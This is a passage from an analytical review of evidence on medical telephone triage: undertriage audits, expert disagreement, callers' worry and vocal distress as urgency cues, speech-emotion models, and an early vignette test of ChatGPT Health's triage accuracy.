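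Atypical symptoms plausibly lead to undertriage, but these 31 calls can't establish it, because the researchers had no correctly triaged calls to compare them with. People with harmless complaints also ramble and play things down. The researchers also knew, as they listened, that an ambulance had followed every call. They describe digestive illness (24% of the 327 cases), circulatory illness (19%) and respiratory illness (15%) as over-represented, but don't give the shares among the helpline's other callers.

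### Judging a call when the outcome is known

On 29 December 2017 Naomi Musenga, a 22-year-old woman in Strasbourg, rang the emergency medical service with severe abdominal pain and said in a weak voice that she was going to die. The call-taker replied that everyone dies some day and told her to ring a private doctors' service herself. A doctor from that service eventually saw her and called for an emergency team, but she died in hospital the same day. The French health inspectorate found that the call-taker should have passed the call to a doctor. In 2018 the Strasbourg prosecutor attributed the death to paracetamol poisoning over several days. Her family disputed this finding. In 2024 a court convicted the call-taker of failing to assist a person in danger.

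One recording is enough to prove that this can happen. A caller told an emergency service that she was dying, and the call ended without a doctor hearing about her, so the rule meant to protect her failed. The recording can't show how often such calls occur, which depends on all the unpublished calls, or that an ambulance sent at once would have saved her, particularly if the poisoning was already days old.

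Musenga was Black, and many people in France suspected racism. They may be right, but a single call can't rule out other explanations, such as that the call-taker mocked anyone with stomach pain. To tell these apart, an investigator would need to hear how the same call-taker treated White callers who sounded just as ill.

Everyone who hears the recording of Musenga's call now knows how it ended. This invites hindsight bias, the tendency to exaggerate how predictable an event was once its outcome is known. The bias hardly matters for her call, because mocking a caller in pain is wrong whatever happens next, but it matters a great deal when the nurse was polite and the decision was arguable. Dutch law requires a root cause analysis of every serious adverse event (one that ends in death or severe harm). The analysts already know that the patient died or nearly died, so whatever the nurse left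 out of the conversation looks like the cause.

### Missed heart attacks compared with ordinary calls

To reduce this bias, Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues, in *Missed Acute Coronary Syndrome During Telephone Triage at Out-of-Hours Primary Care*, mixed calls that had ended badly with ordinary ones. Nine Dutch out-of-hours services had registered 15 serious adverse events involving missed ACS between 2013 and 2017, 10 of which were cardiac deaths. The team matched each event with eight calls about similar symptoms, from patients of the same age and sex, that had not led to such an event. Two researchers noted the details of each call without knowing which group it belonged to. Each percentage below leaves out calls in which that subject never came up.

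| | Missed ACS (15 calls) | Comparison calls (120) |
|---|---|---|
| Pain behind the breastbone or in the left front of the chest | 36% | 75% |
| Patient takes cardiovascular medication | 38% | 64% |
| Caller expressed concern | 90% | 60% |
| Nurse consulted the supervising GP | 87% | 49% |
| GP took over the call | 40% | 10% |
| High urgency | 33% | 75% |

With so few missed cases, the differences in medication use and concern could be due to chance. The paper's conclusion wrongly describes medication use as more common in the missed cases. The difference in pain location fits the Copenhagen calls, where abdominal pain also masked heart attacks.

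Erkelens and colleagues conclude that none of this would help a nurse prevent the next disaster, and a rough calculation supports them. The services handled around 50,000 contacts about chest discomfort in those five years. Suppose a quarter of these patients had pain somewhere other than the usual place, as in the comparison calls. A rule that treated them all as emergencies would then send help to about 12,000 people in order to reach nine or ten of the 15.

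In 13 of the 15 missed cases, the nurse had consulted the GP. This is surprising, because consulting the GP may be one reason why nurses do better than the script on chest pain. Consultation may still have helped other patients, since anyone saved by the GP's advice would be among the comparison calls. But the figure suggests that nurses sensed something difficult about the missed cases, and that a second opinion from someone who also couldn't see the patient did not always help.

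A service that learns only from serious adverse events is also learning from a small and unrepresentative sample of undertriage. Five of the 15 patients had been rated high urgency, so whatever went wrong for them may have happened after the triage call. Most undertriaged heart attacks never become serious adverse events. In the study of 2,023 chest discomfort calls, about 26 patients had ACS and a low final urgency. At that rate, 50,000 calls would include more than 600 such patients.

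### How far experts agree

Fifteen experienced GPs then judged the recordings. Two listened to each call independently, without knowing its outcome, although they knew the set included some cardiovascular disasters. They rated the triage as unsafe in 73.3% of assessments of missed cases and 22.5% of assessments of the comparison calls. Their usual reasons were that the nurse had not properly checked airway, breathing, circulation and alertness, or had not told the caller when to ring back.

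So the experts noticed something, even though the researchers had found little of use with their checklist. Erkelens and colleagues suggest that the experts may have reacted to the style of questioning or to emotion in the voices. A simpler possibility is that they reacted to the nurse's decision. Nurses had given a low urgency to 67% of the missed cases and 25% of the others. A listener who called every low-urgency decision unsafe and ignored everything else would have done about as well as the experts.

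The experts also disagreed with one another. Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues (2020), in *Limited reliability of experts' assessment of telephone triage in primary care patients*, report an intraclass correlation of 0.16 for the safety ratings. In its basic form the statistic is

intraclass correlation = variance between calls / (variance between calls + variance within calls).

The variance between calls reflects real differences in how safe the calls sound, and the variance within calls is the disagreement among people who heard the same recording. The intraclass correlation would be 1 if all experts agreed on the rating for each call, and 0 if their ratings had nothing to do with the call. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen, 2019) distinguishes versions that count one rater's being consistently harsher than another as disagreement from versions that ignore it. By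 a common convention, set out in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good.

At 0.16, about a sixth of the variation in the ratings comes from the calls, and the rest depends on who was listening and on chance. Over all 270 assessments, the experts chose "unsafe" 28% of the time. If one expert called a recording unsafe, the chance that the second would do the same was therefore about

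0.28 + 0.16 × (1 − 0.28) ≈ 0.40,

or 40%, compared with 28% if the second had not listened at all. They would still agree on about two thirds of the calls, but mostly because both said "safe".

The experts clearly separated missed cases from ordinary calls (73.3% against 22.5%), but they agreed little overall. The missed cases were only one ninth of the recordings, so the gap between the two groups accounts for about 13% of the variation in the ratings, which is most of the 16% that the experts had in common. They seem to have hardly agreed at all on which of the 120 ordinary calls were unsafe. The sample is small, and the confidence interval for the intraclass correlation runs from 0.00 to 0.32, so the true agreement could be twice as high or absent.

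This matters to anyone who pays experts to label calls for a triage model. With one expert per call, most of the variation in the labels would come from the expert. Averaging several opinions helps, and the usual formula for the reliability of an average of k raters is

k × 0.16 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.16).

| Experts per call | Reliability of their average rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.28 |
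| 5 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.66 |
| 21 | 0.80 |

Few developers will pay 21 GPs to listen to every call. A model trained on a very large number of calls with one rating each can average out some of the experts' disagreement, as it can a nurse's random mistakes. But a developer who tests the model against single ratings still couldn't tell whether it was good or mediocre. Averaging also doesn't correct errors that the experts share, such as a belief that stomach pain in a talkative caller is harmless.

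### The Danish call audits

To make expert judgement more consistent, the Danish researchers Graversen, Pedersen and colleagues, in *Quality of out-of-hours telephone triage by general practitioners and nurses*, adapted a Dutch rating form into the Assessment of Quality in Telephone Triage, which has 24 items and a manual that defines each score. One item rates the triage decision from 1 (severe undertriage) through 4 (optimal) to 7 (severe overtriage). Raters disagreed when they used all seven points, but agreed acceptably once the researchers reduced the scale to whether or not the call was "clinically relevant" undertriage, meaning a score of 1 or 2.

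Denmark was a convenient place to use the tool because it had two kinds of telephone service. In the Central Denmark Region, GPs answer out-of-hours calls themselves, without decision software. In Copenhagen, nurses answer most calls and must use decision software, while doctors from various specialties take the rest. Graversen, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, had 24 doctors rate 1,294 random calls after students covered identifying details with beeps.

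| | GPs | Nurses with software | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 423 | 430 | 441 |
| Clinically relevant undertriage | 7.3% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| Clinically relevant overtriage | 4.3% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| Average length of call | 2 min 57 s | 4 min 44 s | 4 min 1 s |

Nurses undertriaged half as often as GPs and overtriaged twice as often. Only one doctor rated each call, which would be a serious weakness in training labels but matters less here because random disagreement affects all three groups alike. A shared bias would not cancel out in this way, and the researchers found that assessors were more lenient towards calls handled by people from their own professional background. Because every assessor was a doctor, this bias could only have worked against the nurses, so it can't explain their low rate of undertriage.

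The prejudice may show in the mark out of ten that the same assessors also gave each call for overall medical quality, where GPs had a median of 7 and nurses 6. Yet on the same form, the assessors recorded that GPs had failed to ask the essential questions in 36% of calls and nurses in 28%, so the two labels ranked the professions in opposite orders. A developer who chose the overall mark as a proxy target would be rewarding a model for sounding like a GP.

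The audit doesn't show why the nurses undertriaged less. They had software, unlike the GPs, and earned an hourly wage, while the GPs earned a fee for each service. Nurses could also hand a difficult call to a doctor. The assessor then judged only the nurse's part, which counted as optimal if handing over was right.

In *Factors associated with undertriage and overtriage in telephone triage*, Graversen, Pedersen and colleagues then compared 806 of the random calls, all triaged by GPs or nurses, with 405 calls that they expected to be riskier, from or about patients aged 30 or over with abdominal pain. Undertriage was somewhat more common in the high-risk group (7.9% against 5.5%). Nurses again undertriaged less often than GPs (0.47 times the risk) and overtriaged more often (3.9 times the risk).

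Among the high-risk calls, assessors found undertriage in 13.2% at night and 6.4% in the day or evening. The assessors knew the time of each call and may have applied a different standard at night. But the English study of NHS 111, which used hospital admissions instead of opinions, also found more undertriage after midnight. The effect is probably real, since it appeared with two methods that have different weaknesses. The cause could be tired staff or stricter gatekeeping when fewer appointments are available.

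The evidence on age is weaker. Undertriage affected 11.3% of calls about patients aged 60 or over and 6.3% of calls about younger adults, but the difference could be due to chance. As in the Tokyo study, the older group may also have included more seriously ill people. In the random calls, the researchers found no link with age, sex or time of day, but with only 44 undertriaged calls, they could have detected only a large effect.

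A rater who hears only the recording knows only what the conversation revealed about the patient. If a nurse never asks about a head injury and the parent never mentions one, advice to stay at home will sound reasonable to both the nurse and the rater. These audits therefore find decisions that were wrong given what the caller said, but tend to miss errors caused by questions the nurse didn't ask.

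### Test calls with a known answer

Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the patient's story themselves. For *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* (2008), Derkx, Rethans and colleagues trained lay people to ring 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres and pretend to need help. The centres had agreed to take part in a study but did not know they had been chosen, and none detected a test call. The callers presented seven cases three times at each centre, for a total of 357 calls. A panel of GPs had listed the questions a nurse must ask in each case, and a second panel had agreed on the right advice.

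Nurses asked 21% of the required questions on average. They rated urgency correctly in 58% of calls, too low in 41% and too high in 1%.

Six of the seven cases formed pairs. The two versions in each pair began the same way and differed in one detail, which the caller revealed only if the nurse asked. Patients without the detail could safely stay at home, while those with it needed to see a doctor that evening. There were 51 calls for each version.

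| Caller's problem | Detail that made it urgent | Right advice without the detail | Right advice with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with a nosebleed | Several new bruises | 96% | 2% |
| Adult with a fever | Irregular use of malaria tablets | 94% | 22% |
| Vomiting child aged 5 | Head injury that afternoon | 96% | 2% |

This is a paired-edit test carried out on people. If Derkx and colleagues had used only the harmless versions, they would have reported that nurses were right about 95% of the time. The urgent versions show that the nurses were mostly giving everyone the same advice. Of the 153 calls that needed a visit, 17 led to one, and in 7 of those the researchers could find no medical reason for the decision. (The percentages in the paper's table imply 13 correct calls instead of 17, which makes no difference to the point.)

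Some nurses asked the right question and then misjudged the answer. One heard about the bruises, said something might be wrong with the caller's blood, and advised seeing a doctor the following week. GPs rang back six of the callers who had mentioned malaria tablets and told four of them to look after themselves. One centre asked 42% of the required questions, twice the average, but gave the right advice in only 52% of its calls.

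If nurses leave out most of the required questions in ordinary calls, as the low score for questions suggests, anyone who looks back at a call that ended in disaster will almost certainly find that the nurse left some out, whether or not it made any difference.

But the 41% is not an estimate of how often Dutch services undertriaged real patients. Three of the seven cases, or 43%, needed a visit, and the researchers designed them so that a nurse who didn't ask would get them wrong. With five such cases, the same nurses would have had a much higher rate of undertriage. Real callers also volunteer information. A father might well mention that his son hit his head that afternoon, but the actor was told to mention it only if asked.

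The researchers excluded cases needing immediate care for practical reasons, and they note that nurses are known to be very accurate when urgency is high. The study therefore provides no evidence about calls for crushing chest pain or a stroke. It is also old, and most Dutch services now use decision software, which Derkx and colleagues recommended that services consider.

A Norwegian study used actors to test whether AI can help nurses ask better questions. In *Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation*, Fotland, Berge and colleagues (2026) had 22 nurses handle the same 15 cases twice, five months apart. The second time, the nurses used a prototype that suggested what to ask next and filled in the notes as they confirmed or ruled out each symptom. A rater scored the calls with the Danish form. Across 320 pairs of calls, medical quality rose from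 6.83 to 7.16 out of ten, but the accuracy of the triage decisions did not change significantly. Nurses became worse at establishing where the patient was and at making sure the caller could understand and follow the advice.

Even the small gain in quality may not be due to the software. No group of nurses repeated the cases without it, so some of the improvement could come from practice. The developers had also trained the prototype on the 15 test cases, which a real service could not do with its future callers. Unlike the Dutch nurses, the Norwegian nurses knew that the callers were acting, so they may have performed better than usual both times.

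### Accent, language and ethnicity

Test calls would be a good way to find out whether triage staff treat callers differently because of their accent or ethnicity. Two actors could read the same script in different accents, or one actor could give two surnames, and any consistent difference in the advice would have to come from the nurse. Derkx and colleagues changed only medical details, and the Norwegian cases did not isolate accent or ethnicity either. Published experiments that vary only the caller's accent or surname on medical triage lines are hard to find.

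The audits of real calls can't fill the gap. Graversen and colleagues had no information on callers' ethnicity, and they removed calls in which the caller spoke neither Danish nor English or was not with the patient. Language difficulties and callers being away from the patient both appear among the undertriaged calls in Copenhagen. A friend who rang about a woman's dizziness had language difficulties, and the call scored 56% for communication, one of the lowest marks in the sample. Another caller, whose father was in pain, could not put him on the line because he was somewhere else. An audit that leaves out such calls probably underestimates undertriage, and it can't estimate undertriage for callers who don't speak the language.

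An experiment with accents would have to be large. For the Danish audit, Graversen and colleagues calculated that they needed 435 calls per group to detect a difference of five percentage points in undertriage. On that basis, comparing two accents would take 870 calls, more than twice as many as Derkx and colleagues made. The callers also could not pretend to have a heart attack, because that would take an ambulance away from someone who needed it. The experiment could therefore test how nurses respond to accents only in patients whose lives are not in immediate danger, such as those with a fever.

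## Whether worry and tone of voice track medical urgency

Software that analyses medical calls can use how callers sound as well as what they report. How they sound helps with triage only if serious illness makes callers worried and the worry shows in their voices. Researchers in Copenhagen tested the first condition by asking callers how worried they were, without analysing their voices.

### Self-rated worry and hospital stays

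For 17 days in January and February 2017, a recording asked people waiting on Copenhagen's medical helpline to rate their worry from 1 (minimal worry) to 5 (maximum worry). A third of callers agreed to take part. *Self-rated worry is associated with hospital admission in out-of-hours telephone triage* (Gamst-Jensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) linked 11,338 of these calls to the Danish hospital register. Within two days of the call, 581 patients had begun a hospital stay of at least 24 hours.

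Maximum worry went with 6.1 times the odds of a hospital stay compared with minimal worry. The paper gives the number of stays only for the top rating, but its odds ratios allow an estimate for the others:

| Worry rating | Callers | Hospital stays | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,073 | about 22 | 2% |
| 2 | 2,396 | about 40 | 2% |
| 3 | 4,088 | about 149 | 4% |
| 4 | 2,283 | about 205 | 9% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 170 | 11% |

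If the helpline had given high urgency to every caller who rated their worry at 4 or 5, it would have flagged a third of callers, covering about 64% of the patients who were later admitted to hospital. A random third of callers would have covered only a third of those patients, so worry does help predict admission. But the rule would have missed about 210 admitted patients whose callers rated their worry at 3 or lower.

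Some of the information that worry conveys is already on file. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds ratio for hospital admission at maximum worry fell from 6.1 to 4.0, because older people are both more worried and more often in hospital. It fell to 3.1 when the researchers also adjusted for past illness, who was calling and the reason for the call. That reason was only a broad category, such as illness or injury, and was missing for about a quarter of calls, so the study doesn't show how much worry would add for a nurse who has already heard the symptoms. Gamst-Jensen and colleagues also acknowledge that patients who show their worry may be more likely to be admitted, in which case worry would predict admission partly because it influences doctors.

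### The same rating from different callers

Several later papers use the same 17 days of calls, so they add detail but not independent confirmation. *Characteristics and triage in older citizens calling a semi-acute medical helpline in Denmark* (Johansen, Folke and colleagues, 2025) covers the 1,525 patients aged 65 or over. Worry was rated 4 or 5 for more than half of them, including 70% of those who went on to a hospital stay but also half of those who didn't. A low rating is much less reassuring when the patient is old, because 9% of older patients with a rating of 1 or 2 went on to a hospital stay, the same share as among patients of all ages with a rating of 4.

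The meaning of a rating also depends on who gives it. Johansen and colleagues report separate figures for patients who phoned for themselves, and subtracting these from the totals gives the figures for relatives and friends:

| Worry rating | Hospital stays when the patient phoned | Hospital stays when a relative or friend phoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 7% (11 of 160) | 12% (12 of 101) |
| 3 | 9% (21 of 231) | 24% (51 of 212) |
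| 4 or 5 | 20% (73 of 364) | 32% (147 of 457) |

Moderate worry in a relative was at least as strong a warning sign as severe worry in a patient, probably because people who are very ill often have someone else call for them. Software that scored worry without knowing who was speaking would rate the patient's call as more urgent.

In one study, more than half of the parents of seriously ill children did not report high worry. Gren, Pedersen and colleagues (2022), in *How parents express their worry in calls to a medical helpline*, studied calls about 2,857 children aged 11 or under, of whom 55 had a hospital stay of at least 24 hours. Children whose parents rated their own worry at 4 or 5 had 3.3 times the odds of such a stay, compared with children whose parents rated it at 1 or 2. But of the 55 children who stayed that long, 31 had a parent who rated their worry at 3 or lower.

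Recordings of these calls suggest why. The least worried parents tended to ring early in the illness, before the child became very unwell. Parents of children with a chronic disease were often less worried, perhaps because they had seen the symptoms before, even though these children may be at higher risk. Very worried parents more often described a child who was getting worse, or a treatment that wasn't working.

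Call-handlers were also more likely to undertriage seriously ill children whose parents were calm. Among parents whose child later needed a hospital stay, call-handlers initially told 5 of the 9 least worried to stay at home, but only 3 of the 24 most worried. The numbers are small, and a child whose parent rings early may have few symptoms to report, so the parent's calm may not have caused the difference.

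Worry also varies with background. *Possible associations between callers' degree-of-worry and their socioeconomic status* (Thilsted, Folke and colleagues, 2021) found that 55% of adult callers of non-Western origin rated their worry 4 or 5, compared with 36% of callers of Danish origin. Callers with little education were also more worried than those with a medium level of education. The researchers adjusted for age and sex but not for how ill the patients were. If the groups were equally ill, a service relying on the rating would overtriage more callers of non-Western origin and miss more urgent illness among Danish ones. If callers of non-Western origin were sicker, which is plausible given their higher rates of disease in Denmark, some of the difference would be justified.

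### Why showing the rating made no difference

Gamst-Jensen, Christensen and colleagues (2019) also used these calls for a randomised trial, *Impact of caller's degree-of-worry on triage response*. The computer showed call-handlers the worry rating in a random half of the 11,413 calls. Call-handlers arranged care in person for 53.6% of callers when they had the rating and 52.5% when they didn't. The trial therefore found no clear effect (odds ratio 1.05, 95% interval 0.98 to 1.14).

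Interviews with 13 call-handlers suggested that many had hardly used the worry rating. It was displayed too far from the main patient details, on screens that one of them called "a forest of information", and another new system had started at the same time. Some didn't trust callers to rate their own worry, or thought that asking them to do so put too much responsibility on them. Others thought they could already hear how worried callers were.

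Call-handlers were more likely to arrange in-person care for the children of very worried parents. The odds were 2.2 times those for children of the least worried parents, although the worry rating was visible in only about half of the calls. The call-handlers may have been responding to the symptoms that caused the worry. In *Video triage in calls concerning children with fever*, call-handlers also chose video more often when parents were more worried, but the parents reported their worry only after the call, and 42% replied.

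The trial is weak evidence against using worry because call-handlers ignored the rating and because the trial measured only how many callers got care in person. Even if call-handlers had used the rating well, that total could have stayed the same, since they might have brought in more of the worried callers and fewer of the unworried. A better test would take the patients who later needed a hospital stay and compare how many in each half of the trial had first been told to stay at home.

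### Distress in cardiac arrest calls

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, so every patient needs help at once. Any difference in how calm or distraught callers sound can't come from how urgent their cases are. The call-taker has to recognise the arrest and then coach the caller through chest compressions. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, call-takers fail to recognise up to a quarter of arrests during the first call.

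Researchers usually grade callers with the Emotional Content and Cooperation Score, which has five levels:

1. The caller speaks as in normal conversation.
2. The caller is anxious but cooperative.
3. The caller is moderately upset but cooperative.
4. The caller is uncooperative, yells and doesn't listen.
5. The caller is hysterical and beyond control.

Most callers are calm even when they report a suspected cardiac arrest. Ngo, Birnie and colleagues (2022), in *Emotions in telephone calls to emergency medical services involving out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, reviewed 13 studies of such calls. The largest covered 6,449 emergency calls to two North American centres. The average emotion score for suspected cardiac arrests was 1.22 at one centre and 1.44 at the other, only slightly higher than the averages of 1.05 and 1.2 for all calls.

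Dispatchers may find a cardiac arrest harder to recognise when the caller is completely calm. Chien, Chien and colleagues (2019) reviewed 367 calls about cardiac arrests in northern Taiwan, of which dispatchers recognised 68%. The odds of recognition were 2.3 times as high for anxious callers (levels 2 and 3) as for calm ones (level 1). The anxious callers also gave clearer answers about whether the patient was breathing, which may explain the difference better than their tone does.

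A caller's distress can help dispatchers recognise a cardiac arrest but make it harder for them to give instructions. With the 31 highly distressed callers (levels 4 and 5), dispatchers recognised the arrest in a median of 29 seconds, compared with 38 seconds for the other callers. But they gave instructions for chest compressions in only 54% of these calls, compared with 86% of the rest, because some callers refused or were too distraught.

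Tuffley, Folke and colleagues (2023), in *Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander's emotional stress state*, graded 655 calls in Copenhagen and found that dispatchers recognised cardiac arrests about as quickly whether or not the caller was emotionally stressed. The median time to recognition was 73 seconds with stressed callers and 74 with the others. However, the study included only arrests that a dispatcher had recognised, so it can't show whether dispatchers miss more arrests when the caller is calm.

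In the study, distress depended strongly on who was calling. Only a third of the callers counted as stressed, even though the definition included simply voicing worry about the patient. Relatives made 86% of the stressed calls and 41% of the others, while health professionals made 2% and 33%. A model that used distress to measure urgency would often rate a cardiac arrest as less urgent when a nurse called than when a spouse did.

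Distress does seem to track urgency to some extent across a wider range of emergencies. In *Emotional distress of callers requesting emergency medical communication center assistance* (Ng Ping Cheung, Beringer and colleagues, 2026), French dispatchers scored callers' distress in 805 calls. Patients were more likely to die or go to intensive care when the caller scored higher, a pattern unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0007). But only 25 patients had either outcome, and 92% of all callers were at level 1 or 2. The dispatchers also scored distress after hearing what was wrong, so an alarming story could have made a caller sound more distressed to them.

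In a Swedish study in Ngo and colleagues' review, operators rated the emotions in 146 emergency calls, and fear was more closely linked than anger to how much help they thought the caller needed. The study didn't measure how ill the patients were. The review also describes three Norwegian calls about one patient in cardiac arrest. Hostility grew between the caller and the call-takers, the ambulance left late, and the patient died. A model trained on operators' judgements of need could learn to rate angry callers as needing less help.

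### How software turns a voice into a score

A typical speech model works in four steps:

1. The software separates the caller from the call-taker and cuts the caller's speech into short segments.
2. It converts each segment into numbers. Older models use acoustic features that researchers choose, such as pitch, loudness and voice breaks. Two common ones are jitter, which is tiny variation in pitch, and shimmer, the same kind of variation in loudness. Newer models often use learned representations, which are numerical summaries from a neural network that has already processed a large amount of speech.
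3. The developer pairs the numbers with labels for past calls. A label might be a rater's judgement that the caller sounds afraid, or a hospital's finding that the patient had a heart attack.
4. A classifier learns which patterns of numbers go with which label. For a new call it produces a score, and the service chooses a cut-off.

Nothing in the second step measures urgency. If the labels are emotions, the score estimates how a human listener would label the emotion, and someone then has to assume that this emotion indicates illness.

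Much of the research on real emergency calls is of this kind. In *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition*, Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers (2021) trained a neural network on a widely used research collection of emotional speech, then applied the same design to 440 conversations with 485 speakers from CEMO, a collection of real French emergency calls. Callers most often expressed fear, anger, and positive emotions such as relief. They found real emotions more complex than acted ones, because people express them in such varied ways. A later paper on the same calls, *Multiscale Contextual Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition in Emergency Call Center Conversations* (2023), examines how a caller's emotion follows from the previous turn in the conversation. For example, a caller may sound relieved because the call-taker has promised an ambulance, even though the patient has not improved.

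Software can also ignore the voice and use only the words. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes a Copenhagen model for recognising cardiac arrest that transcribes the call and then classifies the text. The model later went through a randomised trial in the city's emergency service, but the trial provides no evidence about tone of voice.

### Models trained on emotion and models trained on illness

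Two studies of cardiac arrest calls show how much the choice of label matters. *Early recognition of a caller's emotion* (Chin, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021) used 337 calls from Taiwan, all about patients in cardiac arrest. Reviewers rated each caller's emotional state, and a classifier learned to predict their ratings from the sound of the call. It detected 39% of the emotionally unstable callers and correctly classified 98% of the stable ones. When it used only the first ten seconds of each call, it detected 52% of the unstable callers.

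The reviewers had rated 25 of the 337 callers (7%) as unstable. At the reported rates, the model would flag about 15 calls. A model that matched the reviewers perfectly would flag all 25 and rate the other 312 callers as stable, although each of them was with somebody whose heart had stopped. Chin and colleagues suggest using the model to screen out stable callers so that dispatchers can focus on unstable ones. That could help dispatchers decide whom to calm down, but using it to set priorities would be dangerous.

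Rafi, Gangloff and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Detection*, trained models on the medical outcome instead. They measured pitch, loudness, jitter, shimmer and similar features in 410 calls about cardiac arrests and 410 about other problems, all from the emergency centre in Rennes. Their best model scored 0.75 (confidence interval 0.67 to 0.82), where guessing would score 0.5. The model used no words, so the sound of the call carried some information about whether the patient was in cardiac arrest.

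A model like this can learn to associate a flat voice with cardiac arrest if people beside the patient often speak that way, so it doesn't depend on urgent callers sounding upset. But it may also learn differences between callers that have little to do with the illness. A patient in cardiac arrest can't phone, so someone else made all 410 arrest calls, while some of the comparison callers were presumably patients. Pitch and vocal resonances also differ between men and women. The model could partly be detecting that the caller is a bystander, or a woman, and the study didn't test for either.

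Half of the calls in the study were cardiac arrests, which also makes the result look more useful than it would be in practice. A score of 0.75 would typically allow a cut-off with a sensitivity and specificity of about 68%. If 100 of every 10,000 emergency calls were cardiac arrests, the model would catch 68 of them and raise about 3,170 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. It might still be useful as one input among several, as Rafi and colleagues propose, but it couldn't be used alone to decide when to send an ambulance.

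### Other ways a voice can mislead

The evidence that calm callers and third-party callers can mislead comes from measurements. For other kinds of caller it is thinner.

The evidence that stoic callers understate their symptoms comes mostly from call-handlers' reports. *Factors affecting communication during telephone triage in medical call centres* (Fotland, Midtbø and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 62 studies, many based on interviews. Call-handlers described older people, men and people in rural areas as likely to underreport serious symptoms, and some of the undertriaged callers in Copenhagen did play theirs down. Other callers admitted exaggerating to justify the call. But interviews can't show how common understating or exaggerating is, or whether either changes a caller's tone of voice as well as their words.

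In a severe asthma attack, the patient can become quieter as the breathing muscles tire, so a fading voice may be a sign of exhaustion and worsening illness. A model that associates urgency with loud, fast speech would lower the score just as the patient got worse. None of the emergency call studies above tested this, or how often a model mistakes the effects of alcohol, medication or a cold for an emotion, although all three affect voices in the French collection.

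ILCOR (2024), the international committee that reviews evidence on resuscitation, cites a study in which human call-takers took longer to recognise cardiac arrest when there was a language barrier. In the Danish recordings, Gren and colleagues found five parents who spoke with an accent, four of whom had rated their worry at 4 or 5. Call-handlers interrupted these parents more than they interrupted others and asked them fewer questions about signs such as a stiff neck or a rash. One father, whose Danish was quite understandable, was repeatedly cut short while trying to report his son's fever, wheezing and asthma. Five calls are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that being very worried does not always help a caller.

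It is reasonable to infer that emotion models will misread people who, because of their language or culture, express distress differently from the speakers in the training data. A developer can test this by comparing error rates between groups, provided that the raters who labeled the data didn't misread the same voices.

Accents can also cause errors before any emotion or symptom is scored, because a model that uses words needs an accurate transcript. In the best-known study, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial systems got an average of 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers in ordinary American speech. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, so the size of that gap is out of date. Triage depends on whether systems correctly transcribe the words that determine urgency when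 the line is poor and the speaker is frightened, because a transcript can be 95% correct and still miss a word such as "chest".

### When the sound is itself a symptom

The best reason to use voice is that it can reveal physical signs of illness, such as stopping for breath every few words or suddenly slurred speech, which can be a sign of a stroke. Scripts can fail to use such signs. The Dutch script, for example, gave a low urgency to a third of the breathless patients who could not speak in full sentences. Software that measured pauses for breath could draw the nurse's attention to such patients without judging how worried they were.

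Hearing the patient could also help when a caller's description is unclear. Some people in cardiac arrest still gasp, and a caller may describe this as breathing. ILCOR cites a study in which call-takers didn't recognise an arrest from answers such as "yes breathing, but gasping". In one of the Danish calls about children, a father who was a doctor said his son was breathing 42 times a minute and grunting, and the call-handler asked twice to hear the breathing.

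All of this works best when the patient is near the phone. Someone other than the patient made about three quarters of the Dutch stroke calls, so software that detects slurred speech would usually have analysed a healthy person's voice. The call-taker can ask to hear the patient, but the software must also identify who is speaking and account for how that person normally speaks, because someone who has slurred their words since a stroke five years ago may be calling about a sprained ankle.

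A parent's or spouse's worry may also reflect their knowledge of what is normal for the patient. The very worried Danish parents often had concrete reasons, such as a rapid change or antibiotics that weren't working. A call-handler can learn these reasons by asking why the caller is worried, and an earlier Danish study of 180 callers found that people gave more relevant information when asked about their worry. Call-handlers seldom ask, though, and in a separate Danish study of 200 calls they invited fewer than 2% of callers to say how they felt.

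A cautious service could let worry raise a patient's urgency but never let calm lower it. The Danish study gives a rough idea of the effect. Call-handlers first told the parents of 13 of the 55 seriously ill children to stay at home. If the helpline had arranged in-person care for every child whose parent rated their worry 4 or 5, it would have seen 3 of those 13. It would also have had to see about 350 more children, judging from the published odds ratios.

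## Experiments with written cases given to language models

When a patient types a question to a chatbot, the wording can serve as an urgency cue in place of tone of voice. "My chest feels a bit funny, but my wife says it's nothing" and "crushing chest pain for an hour" could describe the same heart attack. Researchers test how language models handle such messages with vignettes, which are short written cases with an agreed correct urgency. Some researchers count how often the model's answer matches the agreed urgency. Others run paired-edit tests, in which they change one detail of the case.

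Like the Dutch test calls, written cases avoid the problem of missing diagnoses, but the miss rate depends on which patients the researcher invents.

### How ChatGPT Health handled emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within four days Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, had collected 960 of its answers. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as vital signs and blood tests. Each of these 60 vignettes then appeared in 16 variants, which combined the patient's race, the patient's sex, a friend's or relative's misleading opinion, and an obstacle such as poor insurance. ChatGPT Health had to answer with one letter:

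- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Three doctors from the research team set the right answers using clinical guidelines, and they agreed closely (kappa 0.90). Half of the vignettes had one right answer and half had two acceptable ones.

On the vignettes with one right answer, ChatGPT Health was most accurate in the middle of the scale, with 93% correct for B and 77% for C. It told 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, but sent none of them to an emergency department. It undertriaged 33 of the 64 emergency prompts (52%), rating all 33 as C.

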